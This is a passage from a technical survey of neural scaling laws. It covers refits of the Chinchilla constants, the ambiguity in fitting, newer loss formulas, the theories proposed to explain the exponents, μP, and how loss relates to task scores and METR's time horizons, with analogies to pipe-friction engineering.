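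Porian and colleagues found further causes in new experiments. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) lists these as the way Kaplan and colleagues counted compute, the length of the warmup, and settings that needed separate tuning at each scale. During warmup, the developer gradually raises the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the parameters. A warmup of fixed length takes up a larger share of a short run, and at a small budget the bigger models get the shortest runs. The best size at small budgets then comes out too low, which again exaggerates how fast the best size grows with the budget. Froude's predecessors made a similar mistake with the friction on small model ships.

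*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that Hoffmann's advice survived when researchers deliberately perturbed the original analysis.

### Two fits to the same runs

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size in three ways, and the method that fitted the whole formula disagreed with the other two. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original losses, so they read them from the colors of the dots in a published chart, to an accuracy of about 0.01. Of the 245 runs they recovered, they dropped the five with the least training text for the model's size, which the formula fitted badly.

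The published Chinchilla fit had two faults. The fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that the search for the best fit stopped too early. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors later confirmed this. The paper also printed β as 0.28, although a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, that rounding alone makes the data term 13 per cent too large.

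| Constant | Hoffmann, before rounding | Refit by Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion. With Hoffmann's constants, N^α is 4,772, so the size term is 406.4/4,772, or 0.085. D^β is 2,887, so the data term is 410.7/2,887, or 0.142. The next table gives the same calculation under both fits, for Chinchilla and for a model with 100 times as many parameters and tokens, which would take 10,000 times the compute.

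| Model and constants | Size term | Data term | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, Hoffmann | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.227 | 1.921 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 100 times both, Hoffmann | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0.056 | 1.750 |
| 100 times both, refit | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.030 | 1.848 |

At Chinchilla's size, Hoffmann's constants predict 1.45 times as much reducible loss as the refit. For the larger model the ratio is 1.85, or 2.05 with the paper's published rounded constants. The total predicted losses differ by only about 5 per cent, because nearly all of each is irreducible loss. But a developer deciding whether to scale up further needs to know how much reducible loss remains, and the two fits' estimates of that differ by a factor of about two.

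The constants are also uncertain. The standard error of B in the refit is 1,293, more than half its value. Restoring the five dropped runs raises B to 12,530, β to 0.45 and the floor to 1.89. B can hardly be compared between fits, because its size depends on β, much as C depends on m in the Paris law. Hoffmann and colleagues nevertheless reported that the exponent of compute in this fit was between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and traced the narrow interval to the same early stopping.

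The disagreement over the constants matters less for choosing a model size. For Chinchilla's compute, Hoffmann's unrounded constants give an optimum of 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. The refit gives 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues built. If the refit is right, a developer who followed Hoffmann's constants would get a loss only 0.003 higher than the best possible, and about 13 per cent more compute would make up for it. The loss changes slowly with size near its minimum, so a rather inaccurate formula can still lead to a good choice. The best choice is less certain for larger budgets, and at 10²⁶ operations or more, the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

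### Small errors in loss, large errors in compute

Researchers usually report a scaling law's error as a percentage of the total loss, which can make a forecast look better than it is. In the refit, reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.178 when parameters and tokens are in the best proportion. One per cent of Chinchilla's total loss is about 0.02, or an eighth of its reducible loss. Reducing the loss by that much would take about 2.1 times the compute. For the model with 100 times as many parameters and tokens, 1 per cent of the total loss is more than half the reducible loss, and removing it would take about 190 times the compute.

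In a synthetic example of this ambiguity, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves whose misfits were both within 1 per cent of the lowest possible. When extrapolated to 300 times the range of the data, the curves differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Both curves came from one formula with different constants, unlike Goodman's rival predictions, which came from different formulas.

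They then took four published sets of runs, applied the standard fitting procedure to each, and searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits implied amounts of compute that differed by a factor of 14 for one set of runs and 146 for another. Some of that range arises because the standard procedure did not find the best constants, leaving misfits 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. The factors also compare extremes, and a developer may have reasons to reject some of the fits.

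As a remedy, Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a program that divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates the smallest misfit that any point in each box could have. It discards boxes that can't contain a good fit and divides the rest again. The result is a range guaranteed to contain the predictions of all the nearly optimal fits, rather than a single curve. Each prediction takes a minute or two for a formula with three constants, but with five constants and a strict standard of fit, the calculation exceeded their computing budget.

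Ordinary error bars don't make extrapolation reliable either. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* describes a simulation in which nominal 95 per cent intervals had only 61 per cent coverage at scales beyond the data. Such intervals depend on the formula still holding at the larger scale, just as a tolerance limit calculated from shallow concrete beams depends on the formula holding for deeper ones.

### New formulas

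Hoffmann's formula treats model size and data separately, so doubling the text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. In Kaplan's formula, the benefit of more text depends on the model's size. *Skaling* (2026) keeps Hoffmann's separate exponents but adds a coupling between size and data like Kaplan's. When both formulas were fitted to an L-shaped selection of runs from Farseer, a large public set, Skaling's error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of that of Hoffmann's formula. When both were fitted to all of Farseer, its error on those predictions was only about 6 per cent lower.

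Hoffmann's formula also fails at small amounts of data. With the refitted constants, it gives a loss of about 168 for a model trained on a thousand tokens, although random guessing among 32,000 tokens would give only 10.4. It has no way to represent repeated text, which developers increasingly need as they run out of new text. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed a replacement with eight fitted constants:

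L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss from random guessing, which the formula can never exceed. T is the total number of tokens used in training, including repeats, and D is the number of distinct tokens, so training on the same text four times gives T = 4D. The last term represents overfitting, in which a model fits its training text too closely and becomes worse at predicting new text. This term grows with N, so for a fixed supply of text, increasing the model's size beyond some point makes it perform worse.

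Bryant and Liu fitted scaling laws to the runs that used less compute in several collections, then predicted the loss for roughly the tenth that used the most. The errors below are root-mean-square differences between the logarithms of predicted and actual loss, which are close to percentage errors when small.

| Collection | Hoffmann's formula | Bryant and Liu's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's runs | 2.3% | 0.8% |
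| Farseer | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Language models trained on repeated text | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Small models trained on simple stories | 16.7% | 18.3% |

The new formula had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests, which included image recognition and physics as well as language. It did less well on the simple stories, where an older formula for repeated text, by Muennighoff and colleagues, had an error of only about 8 per cent.

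Other new formulas allow for changes of regime. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) joins several power laws at smooth breaks, where the slope changes. On held-out runs from Hoffmann's data, the new formula's typical error was 0.4 per cent, against 1.7 per cent for Hoffmann's formula. For training on repeated text, it was 0.8 per cent, against 6.2 per cent for Muennighoff's formula.

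Flexibility alone doesn't explain these results. Caballero and colleagues also tested three simpler versions that can approximate the same range of curves but have fewer built-in restrictions, such as separate limits for shortages of parameters and of data. On Hoffmann's data, the least restricted version had an error of 1.0 per cent. Busemeyer and Wang found a similar result with their gambles.

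A formula with breaks still can't be used to predict a break that the data don't approach. Caballero and colleagues examined a puzzle on which a small network makes no visible progress for its first few hundred training steps. Even with noiseless simulated data, they could extrapolate past a break only if some of the fitted points were close enough to it. The Göttingen group had the same difficulty with the drag on a sphere.

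### A forecast registered in advance

The tests above used runs that had already finished, so the researchers could have adjusted their methods after seeing the results. Marin, an open research project that trains language models, avoided this by publishing a forecast before its largest run. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a description of one model in its Delphi series, reports that the forecast came within 0.2 per cent of the final loss. The largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters and trained on about 600 billion tokens. Its training took 10²³ operations, over 300 times the compute of the largest run used to make the forecast.

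If Chinchilla's refitted constants applied to this model, a 0.2 per cent error in loss would correspond to an error of about 11 per cent in compute. The forecast was very good for such a large extrapolation. Marin also trained models with 10²¹ and 10²² operations as intermediate checks.

Marin used the same recipe for all the runs, with rules that set the model's size and training settings for each budget. The recipe in Marin's *About Delphi* includes a correction that halves the learning rate when a run has ten times as many tokens. The forecast therefore applies to models trained with this recipe, and a developer who changes the rules has much less reason to trust it.

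*Meta Models* (2026) compares other ways of predicting the seven larger Delphi runs from 81 smaller ones. Three of the larger runs used 10²¹ operations, three used 10²² and one used 10²³.

| Method | Average error in loss |
|---|---|
| Hoffmann's formula plus a learned correction | 0.009 |
| Marin's forecast | 0.018 |
| Hoffmann's formula alone | 0.149 |

The learned correction comes from a neural network that estimates the formula's error. Without the formula, the network's error rose to 0.053, so it relied on the fitted power laws for much of its accuracy. The corrected formula's error was 0.032 on the largest run, compared with 0.005 and 0.006 on the two smaller sizes. It is the best method in the table, but its predictions were made after the runs, unlike Marin's.

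The Delphi runs are also one of the four sets of training runs for which Mlodozeniec and Frei found widely diverging fits. Marin's success therefore strongly supports its own recipe and forecasting method, but it is weak evidence that anyone who fits a standard formula to small runs will do as well.

Physicists have had similar success with models of particle collisions. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a law fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The researchers then trained five more models, and the law predicted their losses to within 0.7 per cent.

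Learned predictors may eventually be most useful for transferring knowledge between model families. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network on records of 144 training runs to forecast scores on tests of ability, which are harder to forecast than loss. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for fitted S-shaped curves. The fitted curves' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones.

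### Comparison with pipe friction

| | Friction in smooth pipes | Loss of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted range | Reynolds numbers from 3,000 to 3.2 million (Prandtl) | 70 million to 16 billion parameters, 5 to 500 billion tokens (Hoffmann) |
| A tested extrapolation | 11 times the highest Reynolds number | Over 300 times the largest compute (Delphi) |
| Variables in the formula | Reynolds number | Parameters and tokens |
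| Conditions to keep fixed | Smooth wall, long round pipe | Text, tokenizer, network design, training recipe |
| Misfit | Under 0.5% for Princeton's formula within its range | Often under 1% of total loss for the newer formulas |
| Constants in another laboratory | Usable to within a few per cent | Need refitting |

Prandtl's data covered three decades, or tenfold ranges, of Reynolds number. Hoffmann's covered a little over two decades of model size and two of data, although some of Kaplan's trends covered more than seven. Because compute is proportional to the product of model size and data, Delphi's extrapolation to 300 times the compute means only about 17 times as many parameters and tokens if both grow equally. That is not much further than the Superpipe's factor of 11.

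The form of the loss formula is a bigger worry than the number of decades. Like the loss formula, the friction formulas of Lees and of Schiller and Hermann added a constant to a falling curve so that it would level off at a floor. They became inaccurate almost as soon as measurements extended further. Prandtl had a physical argument for a logarithmic friction law with no floor. A floor is more plausible for language, since text is partly unpredictable, but its fitted value still depends on the shape of a curve that developers have only partly measured.

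The list of variables is much less complete for language models than for pipe flow. A pipe designer knows from dimensional analysis that density, viscosity, speed and diameter matter only through the Reynolds number. Parameters and tokens are plain counts, with no units to cancel, so the same method can't reduce the list or reveal a missing quantity. The fitted constants therefore also reflect whatever the formula leaves out. Bryant and Liu warn that their constants depend on the type of network, the training recipe and how a developer counts parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in which better training text lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

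A fixed recipe such as Delphi's determines what counts as the same kind of model at a larger scale, much as geometric similarity does for pipes. Engineers can measure whether two pipes have the same shape, but developers have to find by experiment how settings such as the learning rate should change with scale, so the recipe is itself partly an extrapolation.

The scatter is harder to compare. A 1 per cent error in the friction factor changes the pressure a pump must supply by 1 per cent, while the same error in the total loss can lead to a twofold error in compute, or a much larger one. The Princeton experimenters also published their measurement uncertainty. Developers usually train each model in a scaling study only once, and Mlodozeniec and Frei note that standard fitting ignores how much the result would vary if the run were repeated from a different random start.

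Constants also transfer between laboratories much better for pipes than for language models. Saph and Schoder's measurements with water and Nusselt's with compressed air fell on one curve, and even the dispute between the Princeton and Japanese groups concerns only a few per cent. Two language-model laboratories may not even measure loss on the same scale, because they may use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If one tokenizer divides a passage into 250 tokens and another divides it into 200, two models that assign the passage the same probability will have different losses per token, for example 2.0 for the first and 2.5 for the second.

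Hoffmann's rule that model size and data should grow at about the same rate has transferred better than any of the five constants. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a similar result from Google's PaLM 2, and their refit gives a power of 0.51. A developer at another laboratory can reasonably start from that rule, but must train new small models to predict the loss.

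## Proposed explanations of neural scaling laws

Developers can forecast a model's loss without knowing why it follows a power law. With an explanation, they might also work out which constants to refit after changing the training text or method, and where the law will stop holding. Boyle's law also came before its explanation. Robert Boyle found in the seventeenth century that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. Physicists later derived the law by treating molecules as points that take up no space. Real molecules do take up space, which is why gases at very high pressures are harder to compress than the law predicts.

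Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare neural scaling laws with the laws of Boyle, Hooke and Ohm, which scientists discovered by measurement and explained only later. They expect an explanation, but acknowledge that no framework yet robustly predicts the exponents in realistic settings. The leading proposed explanations differ on what determines the exponents.

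### The dimension of the data

A photograph of a face may contain a million pixels, but most of the variation between such photographs comes from far fewer factors, such as the angle of the head and the direction of the light. The photographs therefore lie near a manifold, a curved surface with d dimensions inside a space with many more. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that d determines the scaling law's exponent.

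In their argument, a network with N parameters divides the manifold into about N patches and fits a nearly straight function to each. The width of a patch is then proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a straight fit grows as the square of that width, and the loss grows as the square of the error, so

reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

If d is 2, a network with 16 times as many parameters has patches a quarter as wide, and its reducible loss is 256 times smaller. If d is 40, the same increase in parameters lowers the reducible loss by only 24 per cent.

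Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks, which let them vary the dimension. The measured exponents agreed with the theory. The test is harder for language, partly because the exponent is uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.076 for model size, which implies a dimension of about 53. The refit of Hoffmann's data gives 0.348, which implies about 11. Much of the discrepancy may come from the fitting, since Kaplan's formula had no floor. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the floor can easily reduce the fitted exponent to less than half its proper value.

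Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, including Sharma and Kaplan, added that the dimension matters only when the scarce resource is the one being increased. If a network already has far more parameters than it needs for its data, widening it only averages out random variation, and the excess loss falls as 1/width for any kind of data.

### Many features in few dimensions

A language model may have 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary but represent each with only 1,000 numbers. We can picture each token as an arrow in a space of 1,000 dimensions. At most 1,000 arrows can be at right angles to one another, so many of the 50,000 must overlap, and a signal meant for one token partly activates others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

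For n arrows of equal length in m dimensions, the average squared overlap is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. It is 0.00098 for 50,000 arrows in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. Doubling the width of the model, m, therefore halves the interference, and should halve the loss that the interference causes.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested the idea on a small network that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs the list. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the parameters. With strong weight decay, the network stored only the most frequent features. Its loss came from the features it left out, so the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With negative weight decay, the network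 stored nearly all the features as overlapping vectors, and the loss fell roughly as 1/m for three very different frequency distributions. Highly skewed frequencies gave a steeper fall. This is better evidence than a good fit because they changed the supposed cause and kept the data the same, much as Prandtl did when he put a wire around a sphere.

They then examined four families of published language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, and the exponent of loss against width was 0.91 ± 0.04, a little below the predicted 1. In Hoffmann's models, the number of parameters grew as width to the power 2.52, so an exponent of 0.35 for parameters corresponds to 0.88 for width. But the wider models also tend to have more layers, so the measurements don't isolate the effect of width.

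Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, deal with depth separately:

L = L₀ + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_D/D^(1/3)

Here ℓ is the number of layers, which they think reduce the loss by averaging out one another's errors. The power of 1/3 for data comes from the softmax, the final step that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As the model approaches certainty, the corrections it receives shrink and its progress slows. A model has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the width and depth terms both fall as N^(−1/3). At the best balance of size and data, reducible loss then falls as compute to the power −1/6.

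| Exponent of reducible loss | Liu and Gore | Refit of Hoffmann's data |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.333 | 0.348 |
| Data | 0.333 | 0.366 |
| Compute | 0.167 | 0.178 |

The agreement is good, but the fitted values were already known. Liu and Gore also left out runs with too little training, where they don't expect the formula to apply. They present the fixed exponents as a hypothesis, and Simon and colleagues doubt that the observed exponents are simple fractions.

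### The statistics of language

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent for data from two measured properties of a text. The argument has three steps:

- The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β).
- In a sample of P tokens, random noise hides any correlation smaller than about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore learn to use context only up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)), where the correlation and the noise are equal.
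- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards a floor as n^(−γ). Putting the usable distance in place of n makes the reducible loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple stories written by language models) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

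A model trained on ten times as much text from TinyStories should be able to use context 3.7 times as long, and its reducible loss should be 35 per cent lower.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained models of two designs from scratch. The losses fell at about the predicted rates, though the researchers had not adjusted any constant to match the slope of the overall loss. They also plotted a separate learning curve for each context length. When they rescaled the axes using β and γ, the curves nearly coincided, as drag measurements do when plotted against Reynolds number.

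But the prediction relies on trained models as well as the text, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the models' losses. Long sequences of tokens can't be counted reliably, since most occur only once. Several other kinds of model gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. A bigger limitation is that the usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while current models can take in more than 100,000. In WikiText the correlations start to fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the same β would not apply to a model that could use longer context.

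The predicted exponents are also only about half as large as those fitted to Hoffmann's runs, which matters a great deal in extrapolation.

| Source of the exponent | Exponent for data | Data term after 100 times as much text |
|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta, WikiText | 0.141 | 52% of its former value |
| Cagnetta, TinyStories | 0.185 | 43% |
| Hoffmann's original fit | 0.285 | 27% |
| Liu and Gore | 0.333 | 22% |
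| Refit of Hoffmann's data | 0.366 | 19% |

Liu and Gore suggest that each theory may be right in a different regime. Early in training, a model spreads its predictions over many possible tokens, and the statistics of the text set the exponent. Later it concentrates them on a few tokens, and the softmax sets the exponent instead. This is plausible, but different texts and model sizes could also account for the difference. An experimenter could check by following one model on one text through the supposed transition.

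### Does the law belong to the data?

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the structure of the data as a leading explanation of scaling laws. The usual argument is that text and images contain a few strong patterns and very many weaker ones, whose strength falls as a power of their rank. A network learns the strong patterns first, and with more parameters or data it learns progressively weaker ones. Some researchers conclude that scaling laws are mainly a property of datasets, and that any sufficiently flexible network would show a power law on the same data, although its design would still affect the constants.

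Barkeshli and colleagues showed that neural scaling laws can arise without a power law in the data. They linked 8,192 points at random with about 53,000 connections and generated sequences by moving randomly along the connections. Neither the connections nor the sequences contained a power law. They then trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next point. The loss still fell as a power law, with average exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. But when they trained networks on text from progressively simpler language models, the exponent for parameters changed steadily, while the one for data stayed near 0.5.

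A network's design can also affect its scaling law. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) cites work on networks that calculate the forces between atoms, in which designs with built-in physical symmetries had steeper scaling laws.

Evidence conflicts on whether the exponent depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, compared five optimizers on a simplified regression problem. With data meant to resemble language, the exponent for model size was 0.12 for plain gradient descent and 0.31 for a method that learns weak patterns as fast as strong ones. However, gradient descent had only 2,000 steps, while the other method solved the equations directly, so part of the gap may reflect unfinished training. They also cite a study of real language models in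 which the advantage of newer optimizers such as Muon over the standard AdamW shrank from about 1.4 times to 1.1 times as the models grew, whereas a steeper exponent should have widened the advantage.

Lee, Basil and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a one-layer network in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026). They divided the loss into a part due to lack of confidence and a part due to errors of direction. Under plain gradient descent on small batches, both parts fell with an exponent of about 1/3 as training went on. Under Adam, a close relative of AdamW, the exponents were 0.48 for confidence and 0.08 for direction. But when they chose the best learning rate for each amount of data, the total loss fell with an exponent of 0.341 under both optimizers.

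Larger steps build confidence faster but add more error in direction, and the best learning rate balances the two. This trade-off implies that twice the confidence exponent plus the direction exponent should equal 1. The rule held to within a few per cent for seven optimizers. This agreement is stronger evidence for the mechanism than the value of 1/3 alone, but the network had no hidden layers between input and output.

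These views have different consequences for a developer who changes the training method. If the data determine the exponent, it should stay the same with a new optimizer but may change with a new kind of text. If Liu and Gore are right, it should stay the same in both cases, provided that the model still uses a softmax and stores many overlapping features. If Ramani and Jain's result carries over to language models, the developer has to measure the exponent again for each optimizer.

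The coefficients need refitting whichever of these explanations is correct. If the exponent is fixed at 1/3, an optimizer that lowers c_D by 10 per cent reaches the same loss with 27 per cent less text at every scale, and a few small runs would be enough to measure the reduction. So far, the evidence that exponents stay the same when the optimizer changes comes mostly from a one-layer network, so it would be unwise to skip the new small runs.

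### Tuning a small network for a large one

Theory has been more useful for choosing training settings than for predicting exponents. The best-known result is maximal update parameterization, or μP, a set of rules for changing the learning rate and the initial parameters as a network gets wider.

A unit in a neural network adds up m inputs, each multiplied by its own parameter. At the start the parameters are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only in proportion to √m. Training adjusts all the parameters to push the sum in the direction that reduces the error, so the combined effect of the adjustments grows in proportion to m. If a developer makes the network 16 times as wide and keeps the same learning rate, each training step can change the unit's output 16 times as much.

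For hidden layers trained with Adam, μP makes the learning rate inversely proportional to width. If a rate of 0.004 works best at a width of 256, the rate at a width of 4,096 should be 0.00025. μP also makes the output layer's initial parameters smaller than usual. The features inside a very wide network hardly change from their random starting values with the older scaling, but they keep changing under μP, so the network can learn new features.

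Simon and colleagues reproduce a test on transformers of different widths. With the usual settings, the best learning rate fell as the network got wider. With μP, the best learning rate before the built-in correction for width stayed nearly constant, so a developer could find it on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and use it on a wider one.

This resembles testing a model ship. The change in each layer's output per step has to stay the same, as a dimensionless group does between the model and the full-size ship. Simon and colleagues make a similar comparison with the Reynolds number.

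But μP transfers only the best settings, whereas a naval architect can scale up a model hull's resistance to get the ship's. A wider network normally reaches a lower loss, and the developer still needs a scaling law to predict how much lower. Similarity in fluids holds exactly at any size if all the dimensionless groups match, while the theory behind μP describes the limit of infinite width. Whether μP works for a real network depends on how quickly the best settings stabilize as width increases. Simon and colleagues say the theory does not fully explain how well μP works in practice.

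The basic rules also cover only width. Depth, batch size and the length of training need separate rules, much as Froude needed a separate allowance for friction. In Lee and colleagues' network, the best learning rate for Adam was proportional to the amount of data to the power −0.25, and they cite −0.32 for language models. With ten times as much data, these powers would multiply the rate by 0.56 and 0.48 respectively, while Marin's recipe for the Delphi models would halve it.

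Batch size, the amount of data used in each step, is a closer parallel to similarity. If a developer using plain gradient descent doubles both the batch size and the learning rate and halves the number of steps, training follows nearly the same path. The ratio of learning rate to batch size therefore works much like a dimensionless group, because runs with the same ratio behave alike. With the Adam optimizer, the learning rate should instead grow roughly as the square root of the batch size.

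Changing the parameterization might change the scaling law. Barkeshli and colleagues found preliminary signs that μP makes better use of parameters than the standard settings. If so, the best ratio of tokens to parameters would no longer stay constant as compute grows.

### Has the theory predicted anything new?

Critics object that this research has mostly reproduced regularities experimenters had already found, and that engineers training large models make little use of it. They regard μP as the main exception, but point out that people could have found its rules by experiment or derived most of them from a much simpler network.

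Simon and colleagues concede that theory plays little part in everyday practice, but argue that a theory of one part of training can be useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model. Their examples are scaling laws, rules for transferring settings, methods for tracing a model's output back to particular training examples, and optimizers such as Muon. The scaling laws are a weak example, since they came from measurement. The rules for transferring settings are a much better one. They save developers from tuning their largest models by trial and error, and even if a simpler argument would have led to the same rules, that argument would still have been theoretical.

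The critics are mostly right so far about the exponents. The derivation of pipe friction from the theory of eddies also began by reproducing known curves, and became more convincing when it predicted a different law for soap films. Ramani and Jain propose a comparable test of their theory, in which language models are trained with Muon and AdamW on ordinary text and on data altered to make the strong and weak patterns more equal. Muon's advantage should shrink or disappear on the altered data. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula would be easier to test. A developer could train models on a small part of a new collection of text, use them to measure β and γ, and publish the predicted exponent before training on the rest.

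## From training loss to abilities, and loss as a limit on development

A developer can't tell from a forecast of a model's loss, even one as accurate as Marin's, whether the model will be able to repair a program or answer a question about a contract. The developer also has to predict scores on particular tasks from the loss. Developers usually do this by testing the small models on those tasks, plotting their scores against their losses, and extending the curve to the loss that the scaling law predicts for the large model.

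Some evidence suggests this can work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which models with the same loss tended to get the same task scores, even when they differed in size and amount of training text. Loss then works rather like the Reynolds number. To predict task scores, a developer can treat a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on less as equivalent if their losses are the same.

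### From loss to task scores

In the best case, the score y on a task follows

y = a·e^(cx) + b

where x is the loss and a, b and c are constants fitted separately for each task. If c is 1, e^(cx) is just the perplexity, and the scores lie on a straight line when plotted against it. Suppose the small models fit y = 1 − 0.035·eˣ. They get 30 per cent of the questions right at a loss of 3.0 and 57 per cent at 2.5, so a model with a loss of 2.0 should get 74 per cent.

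Lourie and colleagues checked how often this happens. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, including widely used tests of reading and common sense, and sorted the plots of score against loss by shape. Scores improved smoothly and fitted the formula closely on only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. Among the other 28, some scores got worse as loss fell, some changed direction, and some were very noisy or had no trend. The rest showed what Lourie and colleagues call breakthrough scaling, where scores stayed low over much of the range and then rose steeply.

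A steady fall in loss can produce such shapes when a task requires many correct steps in a row. If the task has 20 steps, a model that gets each one right 80 per cent of the time completes the task about 1 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step it succeeds 12 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent per step, 82 per cent of the time. An experimenter whose models all get fewer than 80 per cent of the steps right would see almost no successes from which to extrapolate.

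On multiple-choice tests, a larger model can have a lower loss on the right answer than a small model and still score worse. Suppose the small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.20, for a loss of 1.61, and no wrong answer more than 0.15. It gets the question right. The larger model gives the right answer 0.30, for a loss of 1.20, but gives one wrong answer 0.40, so it gets the question wrong.

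The result also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two groups followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on computer code, the C4 models appeared to do much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with one measuring text and the C4 models with the other. This is probably because RedPajama includes a good deal of code, so its models have a low loss on code without being correspondingly better at everything else.

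Even the same task can give different results in two laboratories. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that Gadre's group and a second group had both used, and found clear differences in three. On CommonsenseQA, the curve changed direction in one set of results and followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second set of results only because those models covered too narrow a range of loss.

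The figure of 39 per cent applies to one collection of tasks and models, and a different collection could give a higher or lower figure. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may overcome the difficulty. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did fairly well at using small models to predict the scores of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on eight tasks. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four tasks, but the average error on the other four was 6.9 points. That is a large error, since a model that scores 77 per cent instead of a predicted 70 makes almost a quarter fewer mistakes. Scores on those four tasks also fluctuated between neighboring checkpoints (copies saved at successive moments in training), which limits how accurately any formula could predict them.

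A developer can therefore treat the relation between loss and performance on a task as an ordinary correlation with its own fitted range, and has to check it for each task. Forecasting the loss accurately doesn't make the relation between loss and performance any more accurate.

### Trends over calendar time

Outsiders often don't know a model's loss or how much compute went into it, but they do know when it was released. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes forecasts that start from the release date. Some predict a test score directly from the date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on comparisons between models, and then convert that to a test score with an S-shaped curve.

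This is a weaker kind of correlation than any so far, because the date doesn't itself make models improve, whereas speed affects the drag on a sphere and adding parameters affects a model's loss. The date is a proxy for money, research effort and new methods, all of which have been increasing. If one of them speeds up or runs out, the slope changes, and that change can't be predicted from the date.

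The best-known trend of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit organization that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success. In its simplest form the curve is

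p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, k sets the steepness and h is the "50 per cent time horizon", the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. With h at two hours and k at 1, the model succeeds on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, not of how long the model works. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

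METR plots the horizon against release date and fits an exponential. It rejected a straight line and a hyperbola because they fitted models released up to March 2025 much worse. It also rejected a curve that levels off, because there was no sign of slowing and because a ceiling estimated from only the early part of such a curve changes greatly with tiny changes in the data. That is a sensible reason not to publish a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

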